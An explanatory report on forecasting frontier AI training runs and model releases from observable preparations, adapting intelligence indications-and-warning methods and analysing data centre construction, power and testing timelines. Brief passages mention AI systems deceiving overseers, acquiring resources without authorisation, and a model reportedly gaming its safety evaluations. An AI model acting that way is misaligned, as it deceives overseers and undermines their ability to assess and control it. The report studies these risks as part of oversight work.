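# Forecasting Frontier AI Training Runs and Releases from Observable Preparations

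## What is indications and warning analysis, and what could it warn of in AI?

Indications and warning analysis is a method intelligence services use to avoid surprise. Analysts list the steps an adversary would have to take before an attack, watch for those steps, and use what they see to judge how likely an attack is and, with much less confidence, how soon it would come. American agencies developed the method in the early Cold War with the Soviet Union and its allies in mind. It does not depend on having a spy among the adversary's leaders, because large undertakings require preparations that are hard to hide.

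Making a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, is also a large undertaking. The developer needs data centres, chips, electricity, staff and money to carry out a training run, the computation lasting weeks or months that produces the model. It then tests the model and usually releases it in some form. Much of this leaves public traces, so an outsider might hope to tell when a company is about to train or release a major model. How reliable such forecasts are depends on the kind of trace and the event being forecast.

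### Indicators and indications

Cynthia Grabo's 1987 monograph *Warning Intelligence* traces the method to the crises of the late 1940s, particularly the Soviet blockade of Berlin, when a few American analysts began informally listing what a foreign state might do before starting a war. North Korea's invasion of the South in June 1950 took the agencies largely by surprise and led them to formalize this work. Within weeks an interagency group, soon named the Watch Committee, was meeting every week. It lasted 25 years, and Grabo was a senior researcher and writer for it throughout. She also wrote the textbook from which later analysts learned the method.

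That textbook, which came out in a shortened, unclassified edition three decades later, relies on a distinction between two words that non-specialists tend to confuse. In *Anticipating Surprise*, Grabo (2002) defines an indicator as a known or theoretical step that the adversary should or may take in preparing for hostilities. Analysts list indicators in advance. An indication is evidence that such a step is being taken, such as a photograph, a call-up of reservists, an agent's report, or sometimes the absence of something expected. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) links indicators to the question of what to watch for and indications to the question of what is happening now. For an AI developer, "gives outside testers early access" would be an indicator, and a tester's remark that work on an unnamed model has begun would be a weak indication.

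Analysts fill the list from general logic and precedent, the adversary's doctrine, and what the adversary did last time. Knowledge of the adversary's past behaviour is the scarcest of these, and theory cannot replace it. Good items are specific. An experienced analyst may have a dozen separate entries for what a beginner would list as "mobilisation of manpower". A major crisis may involve only a small part of a full list, and collectors will see even less. Grabo says that nobody ever got warning by ticking items off.

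The agencies once sorted their lists into long-range, intermediate and short-range preparations, but mostly gave this up. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia on 20 August 1968 had been waiting at the border since early May, over three months before. In 1956, the whole sequence of preparations for suppressing the Hungarian revolt took a few days. Analysts should therefore measure lead time, the interval between the appearance of a signal and the event it points to, separately for each kind of signal and each kind of event. Grabo prefers to use a plain chronology that orders every item by the date it happened, not the date the news arrived.

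### Strategic and tactical warning

Strategic warning comes early enough for decision-makers to prepare or change course, while tactical warning comes when the event is under way or too close to stop. Davis (2003), writing for the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, instead uses "tactical" for warnings about a specific incident and "strategic" for warnings about changes in the general level of danger. For AI, dividing warnings by available time is more useful because it accounts for how long each recipient needs to respond. A month's notice of a new model is enough time for a researcher to prepare tests, but not for a government to build a data centre.

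Davis also argues that the purpose of warning is to limit damage, and that accurate prediction is only a means to that end. On 15 November 1950, during the Korean War, the interagency committee reached a judgement that Grabo considers substantial warning of a major Chinese intervention. But when the great Chinese offensive came on 26 November, nobody had ordered the American advance to halt or the troops to prepare defences, and the episode went down as an intelligence failure. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) grades warnings on the quality of the analysis, whether the message reached the right people, and whether those people were willing to listen. A correct forecast of a model release can still fail because it doesn't reach the right people or because they are unwilling to listen.

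### Capability and intention

Under an old military rule, intelligence should estimate what an enemy can do, not what it intends to do. Grabo accepts the rule for commanders in the field but rejects it at the national level, where officials and the public want to know what is going to happen. Capabilities are also often hard to estimate, though the rule assumes they are easy. For example, Chinese deployments to Manchuria before the 1950 offensive were probably at least double most estimates of the time.

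Preparations reveal capability, but intent depends on a decision by a few people. Outsiders almost never see that decision and have to infer it. Because a buildup is expensive, states do not ordinarily mass troops, call up reserves and move supplies forward without expecting to use them, so an extraordinary buildup is often the best single evidence of intent. But a state that intends to attack may still not do so. In Grabo's judgement, the United States was likely to attack the Soviet missile bases in Cuba in October 1962. The United States did not attack because Moscow agreed to remove the missiles. An analyst in Moscow could have read the intent correctly and still wrongly forecast an attack.

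Only part of this carries over to AI. A developer that spends billions on chips means to use them, but it could train one large model, run many small experiments or answer customers' questions. An armoured division on a border has far fewer uses. A new data centre is therefore strong evidence that more computing will follow, but weaker evidence of any particular training run. A finished model is little guide to who will get to use it, because the developer can change that decision in an afternoon.

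### Timing and the cry-wolf problem

The method is worst at predicting dates. Grabo reports a study of 162 military operations with a planned starting day, of which about 44 per cent started late, 5 per cent early and 51 per cent on schedule. Weather and administrative trouble were the usual causes of delay. Evidence often becomes scarcer as the day approaches, contrary to what people expect. The conspicuous movements are over by then, and the remaining steps, such as staff conferences and final orders, are harder to observe. She advises analysts to be most confident about whether the adversary is preparing at all, less confident about whether the preparations are complete, and least confident about the date, for which they should offer a range if pressed.

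Delay also causes the cry-wolf problem. Hitler is said to have postponed the attack on western Europe 29 times. Colonel Hans Oster, a Dutch source in German counterintelligence, truthfully told the Dutch of nearly every planned date from 12 November 1939 onwards. When he gave a week's notice of the attack that came on 10 May 1940, they ignored the warning and did not alert their forces.

A false alarm is a warning that is not followed by the event within the stated period. As Oster's case shows, it doesn't have to be the result of a mistake by the person who gave it. A miss is an event that happens without a warning. An analyst can usually reduce misses by warning on weaker evidence, but this produces more false alarms, and officials who remember them will be slower to act next time. How much evidence to require before warning depends on what is at stake. Grabo reckons that even a 10 per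 cent probability of an attack on Pearl Harbor would probably have been enough to get the fleet dispersed.

### Four events in AI

Some analysts have already carried the method into AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues apply it to loss of control, a state in which operators can no longer restrain an AI system. Their seven indicators, among them deception and unauthorised resource acquisition, are behaviours of the AI systems themselves, and a scale from level 0 to level 5 grades how far those behaviours have spread and how much harm they do. Watching a developer's preparations is a different job and needs a different list. It also needs a precise event, and "a new model is coming" covers at least four:

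- **Start of a training run:** the day the main computation begins.
- **Internal deployment:** the developer's use of the model for its own work, before or without release.
- **Restricted release:** access for selected customers, testers or agencies only.
- **Public release:** access for any customer, by subscription, by download or through a programming interface, which lets other software call the model.

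Developers divide the sequence differently. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, for example, lists internal, limited and controlled deployment, then closed release and open release.

The events can be weeks apart. Anthropic made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview available for internal use on February 24, 2026. Its *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its tests, is dated April 7, six weeks later, and access was still restricted then. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had never before published a system card without also offering the model commercially. One model can also be released in two ways. Anthropic later released a single new model as both Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that block work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, with the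 relevant safeguards lifted. A forecast of just "a release" could have referred to either one.

Different groups need warning of different events. Cyber defenders worry about when attackers will get a capable model. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting flaws in existing code, so a restricted release gives defenders a chance to find the flaws first. Rival states care most about training, because a government that wants to match a large run must obtain chips and power long beforehand. Safety researchers want to examine a model before people depend on it. Regulators have an interest in every stage, and some are building warning into their procedures. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes how China is extending its emergency framework (prevent, warn, respond, recover) to AI, though the concrete mechanisms for prevention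 and warning are still under development. More generally, *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) says early notice matters because it may be too late to shape a technology's uses once it is out in the world.

How much notice each group needs follows from the work it would have to fit in, and can only be a rough estimate.

| Event | Who would use a warning | What they would do | Lead time needed (rough estimate) |
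|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a training run | Rival states | Secure chips and power, or change export controls | 12 to 24 months |
| Start of a training run | Regulators | Decide which tests and reports to require | 3 to 6 months |
| Internal deployment | Safety researchers, regulators | Negotiate access, ask about internal safeguards | 1 to 3 months |
| Restricted release | Cyber defenders | Apply for access, free staff to repair flaws | 2 to 6 weeks |
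| Public release | Cyber defenders | Patch the most exposed systems | 1 to 3 months |
| Public release | Regulators | Check the developer's compliance | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Public release | Safety researchers | Prepare tests and a computing budget | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Public release | Rival states | Arrange to study the model | Days |

By these figures, a rival state that learns of a training run on the day it starts has learned of it a year too late. A cyber defender who had learned of Mythos Preview on its first day of internal use would have had six weeks before the restricted release, which is about enough time.

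### What one signal is worth

Two numbers determine how much a signal should change a forecast. The base rate is how often the event happens in a period of that length, before anyone considers a signal. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the signal is if the event is coming than if it is not. Bayes' theorem joins them:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

Odds compare the chance that something will happen with the chance that it will not, so a probability of 20 per cent is odds of 1 to 4. The prior odds are the base rate expressed as odds, and the posterior odds are those the analyst should assign after seeing the signal. If a developer releases a major model in one fortnight out of five (odds of 1 to 4), and a signal is four times as probable before a release as otherwise, seeing the signal multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 4, which is an even chance.

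Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* describes the CIA's trials of the theorem. The method was attractive because analysts judged one piece of evidence at a time and used arithmetic to combine their judgments. Combining several signals is still difficult because they often share a cause. The trials also showed that dramatic evidence can tell analysts little when it arrives late. Suppose a large state has threatened a small neighbour for months and then moves troops to the border. By then, the only believable alternative to invasion is extreme pressure just short of it, and the state would move troops in either case. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, and the news barely changes the estimated probability of invasion. Similarly, signs of final testing don't help predict whether an AI model will be released publicly if the developer would run the same tests for a restricted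 release.

The formula does not remove the need for judgement either. When it was applied afterwards to the Chinese intervention in Korea, it gave odds of 3 to 1 in favour of intervention as of mid-November 1950. Grabo thinks that without the formula, the analysts who knew the evidence best would have said perhaps 5 to 1 at the time.

### Where the comparison with an attack breaks down

Unlike an attacker, who hides the date of an attack, a company selling a model wants customers to know about it, and developers announce most releases themselves. They may still conceal the timing or mislead competitors about it, but only until launch day at the latest. A forecast of a public release is therefore useful only for the days or weeks of notice it gives before the announcement.

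Attacks are also rare. Zlotnick notes that in strategic warning the status quo usually holds, so researchers have few real surprises to test a method on, and analysts must guard against chronic false alarms. AI developers, by contrast, may release something every few weeks. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 was two months old. At that pace, the forecast "this company will release a model within the next few months" is very likely to be correct even if the forecaster has looked at no evidence. Forecasters of releases have plenty of events to learn from, but a correct forecast has little value unless it names the model, the kind of access and the approximate week.

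Training runs and internal deployments are closer to the problem Grabo had. A developer has less to gain from announcing them, and outsiders may learn only later when they began. For example, Anthropic disclosed in the April document that internal use of Mythos Preview had started in February.

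## What happens between ordering the chips and releasing the model?

To list indicators for a new model, an analyst has to know how developers make one. There are about ten steps: chip and power contracts, construction, installation, small-scale experiments, pre-training, post-training, internal deployment, safety testing, restricted release and public release. The order is approximate. Developers usually have several models in progress at once, and they can skip or repeat many of the steps.

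### From contracts to working chips

A developer building a new site starts by ordering chips and securing electricity, usually one to three years before it can train anything there. Builders then put up the halls, substations and cooling plant, which takes between several months and a couple of years. Working hall by hall, technicians install the chips, wire them into one network and find the faulty ones, which takes further weeks or months. These times are rough estimates.

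The developer can train in the first halls while builders work on the rest of the site. It can also rent chips that are already running, or reassign its own chips from serving customers. Either way, it skips construction and installation, so an outsider watching for those steps would get no warning.

### Experiments and pre-training

Before committing to a large run, researchers train many small models to compare datasets, designs and settings. They use scaling laws, which relate the amount of computation to how well a model predicts its data, to extrapolate from these results to larger models. This work is more or less continuous, so it has no clear starting date, and outsiders see almost nothing of it.

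A large training run needs a decision and a schedule. Pre-training takes months of planning and dedicated hardware reservations, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026). A reservation would be an excellent warning of a training run, but probably only the developer and its cloud provider know about it.

Pre-training is the main computation. The model processes an enormous body of text and other data, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts the data better. How long this takes follows from a simple formula:

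**run time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)**

Suppose a training run needs 10^26 operations, which *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives as the reporting threshold in a 2023 American executive order, since revoked. On 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each rated at about 10^15 operations per second, the run takes 29 days at 40 per cent utilisation (the fraction of rated speed that a chip achieves in practice). A run five times as large takes 145 days on the same chips. An outsider who knew the number of chips and the start date, but not the size of the run, could therefore be wrong by almost four months about when it would end.

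### Post-training

After pre-training, developers train the model further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. They fine-tune it on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behavior that scores well. This stage leaves a few traces that outsiders can see. For instance, Anthropic recruits people through data-work platforms to compare its models' answers and to attack the models, so recruitment on those platforms is a possible indicator, though a weak one if the same platforms supply workers for one model after another.

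In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning used about 1 per cent as much computation as pre-training, and no more than about 14 per cent in the largest case they knew. But they also cited estimates that improvements made after pre-training could raise capability by as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation would. A developer could therefore make a model much more capable with little additional computation and almost nothing for outsiders to observe.

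Reinforcement learning has since become a major undertaking of its own. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that a large run had restarted on 28 August. That run was for future versions of Astra, and OpenAI released Astra itself six days later, on 3 September. An outsider who detected heavy training at OpenAI that week could easily have been seeing work on those future versions.

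Developers can also post-train the same pre-trained model repeatedly, so a new model may appear without a new pre-training run or a new site. Its name may not show this. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as updates of Mythos Preview, while Anthropic calls the model behind them new.

### Internal deployment and safety testing

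Staff often start using a model before it is finished. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development" (quoted in Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, 2026). *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as other models that their developers appear to have used before release.

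Developers have also begun to run checks before internal deployment. Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review, its first, before letting staff use Mythos Preview widely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that the model had to pass before internal use, followed by a period of restricted internal deployment. Outsiders learned of both procedures from documents published with the models.

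Much safety testing happens while a model is still being trained. Anthropic tested many copies of Claude Opus 4 saved at different points during training. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that nine of twelve company policies specify when or how often to test, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment. Outside testers worked on GPT-4o from early March 2024 until late June, six weeks after its public release. News that testing has begun therefore doesn't establish that training is over.

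### How the last steps have shortened

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. It spent about six of those seven months on internal use and safety work. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) think more recent models were probably kept internal for less time before release, though exactly how long is often unknown.

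The dates when outside testers got access are easier to find. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen used an AI model to collect them from system cards and testers' reports, then spot-checked the results. The gaps below run from the first recorded outside access or testing to public release, except that GPT-4's starts when OpenAI began recruiting testers.

| Model | First recorded date | Public release | Gap |
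|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| GPT-4o | Early March 2024 | 13 May 2024 | About 10 weeks |
| o1-preview | 3 September 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 9 days |
| GPT-5 | 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 28 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 7 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 11 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 12 days |
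| GPT-5.5 | 2 April 2026 | 23 April 2026 | 21 days |

The gap fell from months to days during 2024 and has since varied between one and four weeks without a clear trend. The median for the five models from 2025 and 2026 is 12 days. That figure excludes models whose developers disclosed no dates, and other testers may have had access earlier. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) provides some corroboration for GPT-5, putting the longest continuous outside access at between two and three weeks.

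Some testers found the time too short. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute could not verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards.

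There is much less evidence on the whole interval from the end of pre-training to release. AutoKaam, a website, reported that pre-training of an OpenAI model codenamed Spud ended on 24 March 2026. It expected the model to launch as GPT-6 in May or early June, but OpenAI released it as GPT-5.5 on 23 April. If the March date is right, the interval was 30 days, compared with seven months for GPT-4. But outside testers were already examining GPT-5.5 on 2 April, which leaves only nine days for the first round of post-training, so the March date may well be too late. The evidence for Claude Opus 4 is firmer. Anthropic trained it partly on web data from as late as March 2025 and released it that May, so at least some of the training took place within about three months of release.

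Staged releases can add time before the public gets a model. METR (2026) published its evaluation of the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, and the public got the model on 9 July, according to Callahan's *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway*, so the evaluation gave readers up to 13 days' notice. GPT-6 Astra went first to selected organisations, with paying users to follow "in the coming days", as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported. A developer may also reveal that a model exists by announcing a delay. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) appeared 27 days before Astra's launch.

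### The table of indicators

Lead times marked "est." are rough estimates, since developers seldom publish the dates that would settle them. The others come from the cases above.

| Step | Visible trace | Typical lead time | Which event it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and power contracts | Announcements, company filings, utility agreements | 1 to 3 years before training (est.) | Start of a training run |
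| Construction | Permits, satellite images | 6 to 24 months before training (est.) | Start of a training run |
| Installation | Chip deliveries, cooling plant in operation, rising power use | 1 to 6 months before training (est.) | Start of a training run |
| Small-scale experiments | Almost none | Weeks to months before training (est.) | Start of a training run |
| Pre-training | Sustained high power use, executives' remarks | From the end of pre-training, 1 to 3 months before public release (est.); 7 months for GPT-4 | Start of a training run (already under way), internal deployment, both kinds of release |
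| Post-training | Recruitment of data workers, developers' statements | Weeks to months before public release (est.) | Internal deployment, both kinds of release |
| Internal deployment | Leaks and staff remarks, often nothing until the system card | 6 weeks before restricted release for Mythos Preview; about 6 months before public release for GPT-4 | Restricted release, public release |
| Safety testing | Recruitment of testers, testers' remarks, announced delays | 1 to 4 weeks before public release | Restricted release, public release |
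| Restricted release | Announcement, named partners | Days to months before public release, if there is one | Public release |
| Public release | Announcement | None | Public release |

The steps with the longest lead times are the least informative about any particular model. A developer may sign a power contract years before its staff design the model that will use the electricity. Outside testing usually concerns one identifiable model but gives only about two weeks' notice.

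### Which steps a developer can skip

Every new model needs computing power and a pre-trained model to start from, and a developer that wants to sell it also needs chips to run it for customers. Most other steps are optional for any given release. A developer may reuse an old site and pre-trained model. Outside testers may get no access until launch day, and many models go to the public without a restricted release first.

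The developer can also skip the public release. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* notes that a company can permanently keep a model for its own exclusive use. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20 per cent expected public deployment. One participant predicted that companies would train a large model, keep it, and sell cheaper models trained to imitate its output, a technique called distillation. Twenty interviews are a small sample, but a forecaster who sees a huge pre-training run should allow for the chance that customers never get the resulting model.

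Forecasts are less reliable when they depend on steps that developers often skip or constantly repeat. If developers often skip a step, its absence is poor evidence that no release is coming, and an analyst who waits for it will miss some releases. Developers repeat post-training and testing constantly, so seeing either one is poor evidence that a release is near (the likelihood ratio is close to 1), and an analyst who issues a warning each time will give many false alarms.

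### What only the developer can see

Outsiders can see only part of this sequence. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI is automating AI R&D, the work of developing and improving AI systems. One is how a company divides its computing between pre-training, post-training, experiments, evaluation, internal use and customers. They expect that leading companies track this meticulously. Outsiders can estimate it from spending, but these estimates miss the fine detail, and many companies stopped disclosing even their pre-training computation in 2024. Staff numbers are easier to estimate because sites such as LinkedIn reveal some of them.

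The most important figure forecasters lack is the share of computing a developer gives to each use, which the size of a cluster doesn't reveal. Cloud providers sometimes have relevant records too. Heim and Koessler point out that a provider could verify how much computation a customer used without learning proprietary details.

Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose more about internal models, including the share of internal computing used to run them. They accept that competitors could use such figures to learn of a new pre-training run well before the model's release. To limit this, they suggest publishing only summaries, delaying publication, or giving the details to auditors and regulators in confidence. These measures would help oversight but would remove most of the early warning for everyone else.

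Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) judge in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that inferring the automation of AI research from indirect signals outside the laboratories would be far less reliable than monitoring it from inside. Their judgement is about automation rather than release dates, but forecasters of training runs face the same obstacle because the best records are internal.

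A few outsiders do see some of what happens inside AI companies. METR (2026), for example, has reported on the AI agents that companies use internally. But METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. A tester who knows that a release is close may therefore not be free to say so.

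## Can data centres and power supplies show when a training run will start?

A large data centre is the hardest preparation for a developer to hide. It takes months or years to build and needs as much electricity as a city, so an analyst can often follow it from the start of construction until its first chips are working. It is much harder to find out what the chips are used for after that.

### How Epoch AI measures a site

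The research group Epoch AI maintains a public database of 99 AI data centres, most of them in the United States. Its *Methodology* estimates that these centres hold 46 per cent of the world's working AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent.

Epoch's researchers usually learn of a site from a news story, a company announcement or a social media post. They then check satellite images for three features that together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellite arrive roughly every three days and are sharp enough to show land clearing and new roofs. To count the fans on a cooling unit, Epoch buys commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

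The fans matter because nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, and the cooling equipment has to remove it. Epoch used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to build a model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its size and its fans. Two formulas turn that into power:

**IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

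**total facility power = IT power × peak PUE**

IT power is the most power that the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole site's power capacity to its IT power. Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has evidence for another figure.

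Permits provide a separate check. American data centres normally need an air quality permit because their diesel generators pollute the air, and the application gives the number and size of the generators. Some applications also include blueprints and the number of buildings planned. Epoch sometimes uses drone footage, including thermal video, to identify equipment and see whether it is running.

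Based on manufacturers' specifications, a site's true cooling capacity could be double or half the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch has not seen errors that large in practice. The model was almost exactly right in the two cases where Epoch learned the true cooling capacity, and in others it gave between 77 and 118 per cent of the comparison figure. But Epoch had tuned the model on those comparison figures, so the test is easier than one on new data. Epoch more cautiously estimates that 80 per cent of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true values.

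Misidentified equipment can cause bigger errors. Epoch once applied its cooling-tower model to air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts (GW), far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious external cooling, so the model doesn't work on them.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images give little idea of how many chips a data centre building holds, which type they are or how much power they use. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study by the Federation of American Scientists, recounts their argument. It accepts that satellite images cannot show what is indoors but defends them as a way to check construction. At both sites the study examined, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, the images did not match what the companies had announced.

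### From chillers to chips at Colossus 2

Colossus 2, a Memphis site owned by SpaceX's AI business, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), shows how the steps fit together. The figures are from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026).

1. An image from 8 September 2025 showed 121 air-cooled chillers. The cooling model put their combined capacity at about 200 megawatts (MW), or 1.65 MW each.
2. By 19 October the gas turbines that power the site looked connected, and Epoch took that as the date when the first chips came online.
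3. A stock market filing by SpaceX later described a first cluster of about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors with 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch reads this as the power of the servers alone and adds 14 per cent for other computing equipment, which gives 239 MW of IT power.
4. An H100-equivalent is a unit of rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic, the low-precision format that Epoch believes most frontier training runs use. Each of these processors counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the cluster comes to 278,000 H100-equivalents.

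An analyst who had only the September image and guessed the chip type correctly would have estimated about 233,000, which is 16 per cent too low but accurate enough for most forecasts. But nothing in the image indicated the chip type, and guessing it wrong can cause a larger error than miscounting the fans.

### Construction times and opening dates

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) named five sites that would probably pass 1 GW of total facility power in 2026, and gave a month for each. Epoch's later records use IT power, so the outcomes in the table require a conversion. A site passes 1 GW of total facility power when its IT power reaches 833 MW at a peak PUE of 1.2, or 714 MW at a peak PUE of 1.4.

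| Site | Land clearing to first operation | Forecast date for 1 GW | Date reached, by later estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 16 months | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (SpaceXAI) | 8 months | February 2026 | Between early April and mid-June 2026 |
| Fayetteville, Georgia (Microsoft) | 30 months | March 2026, "borderline" | Not reached, and no further growth projected |
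| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | 42 months | May 2026 | Probably not reached by the end of November 2026 |
| Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 16 months | July 2026 | About 1 November 2026 |

All five forecasts were too early. Three sites reached 1 GW two to four months late. Fayetteville has stayed below 1 GW. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026) puts its IT power at 636 MW since June, or at most about 890 MW for the whole facility. Meta's site is furthest behind. According to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026), it had 368 MW of IT power in May, the month of the forecast, and an estimated 676 MW at the end of November. On the current schedule, it will pass 1 GW between January and July 2027, depending on the PUE.

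Although the sample is only five sites and one forecaster, it is reasonable to add a few months to each forecast date and to expect that some sites will never reach the stated size. Longer-range forecasts have slipped further. Epoch expected Microsoft's Wisconsin site to be fully operational by September 2027, but Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) now projects the second quarter of 2028.

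The outcome dates are also estimates, because nobody outside the company sees when a hall of chips starts work. By default, Epoch AI assumes that a building begins operating 150 days after its roof is complete, and it allows longer if cooling or power equipment is still missing. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) bases the March date on how long earlier buildings on the site took. In *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, Cleanview, which sells data centre research, also has the site passing 1 GW in March, based on its own satellite analysis.

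Sources disagree about when some of the Abilene buildings began running. On 17 April, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimated that four of the eight were running. Five days later Oracle, which owns the chips, said that 200 MW was operational, enough for only two buildings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) therefore moved its estimated start date for the third and fourth buildings to 23 May, while Cleanview, citing a press release from the builder, reported that they were still not online in June. Each building holds about 50,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, so for roughly two months outsiders could not tell whether another 100,000 of them were working. Oracle settled part of the question on 10 September, when it announced that it had delivered six buildings.

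Revisions to capacity estimates can be large. In June 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Prometheus had 760,000 H100-equivalents by 28 May, which made it the largest AI data centre in the world. Epoch AI has since revised its figure for that date to 419,000.

Even a working site may not be ready for a long training run. Cleanview, citing The Information, reports that Abilene went offline for days at a time during its first winter because of trouble with power and cooling equipment.

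A rival state, though, would want one to two years' warning of a training run, so it could tolerate an error of a few months. At four of the five sites, land clearing began at least 16 months before the first chips came online. The exception was Colossus 2, where the owner started with an existing building.

### How long a training run takes on one gigawatt

Once a site is running, its size limits how fast it can train a model. The run-time formula given earlier also works for a whole site, with H100-equivalents in place of chips. If each H100-equivalent uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, a 1 GW site has about 700,000 of them. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second each, the site performs about 2.4 × 10^25 operations a day. A run of 10^27 FLOP (arithmetic operations), ten times the reporting threshold in the revoked American order, would take about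 41 days.

Newer chips do more work per watt, so the first input needs updating. The table updates it using Epoch's figures for three sites. The last row uses Epoch AI's (2026) projection for a Stargate campus in Shackelford County, Texas, due for completion in late 2028.

| Case | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent | H100-equivalents per GW | FLOP per day per GW | Days for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
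| Starting assumption | 1.4 | 700,000 | 2.4 × 10^25 | 41 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon's Trainium2 chips) | 1.5 | 660,000 | 2.3 × 10^25 | 44 |
| Abilene (Nvidia B200 and B300) | 1.15 | 870,000 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 33 |
| Shackelford County (planned) | 0.55 | 1,800,000 | 6.3 × 10^25 | 16 |

The second input, the useful speed, is less certain. Epoch's unit is based on a peak of about 2 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, so a useful speed of 4 × 10^14 is a fifth of that. A developer that trained in 8-bit throughout and achieved 40 per cent of the peak would finish in half the time, or about 17 days per gigawatt with Abilene's chips.

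The whole Abilene site is larger than 1 GW. At the slower of the two speeds, its 1,019,000 H100-equivalents could complete a 10^27 run in 28 days, or 13 consecutive runs in a year. With construction finished, nothing visible from outside, including the chillers, generators and substation, would change when a new run began.

If a planned run needs more computing power than a developer has, it cannot start until a new site is working, so the site's opening sets the earliest date for the run. An analyst who follows the construction can estimate when that will be. Once the site is open, the start depends on when the researchers are ready, which satellite images do not show.

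### Can power or heat separate training from serving customers?

Heat can show whether a building is in use. On 31 August 2026 an infrared drone video of Meta's Prometheus data centre showed six of the large tents that house some of the company's chips. Only four had bright roof vents. At the power plant next door, turbines with about 69 per cent of the plant's capacity were running, which is consistent with four of the six tents being in use. Epoch concluded that those four were operational.

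The video could not show what the chips were doing, because a chip gives off heat whether it is training a model or serving customers. Epoch notes that a site may do both, as well as run experiments. The amount of power a site uses does not help much either. These sites typically draw an average of 60 to 80 per cent of capacity, and a developer with a popular product could reach that level without training anything. High power use therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence that a large run has begun.

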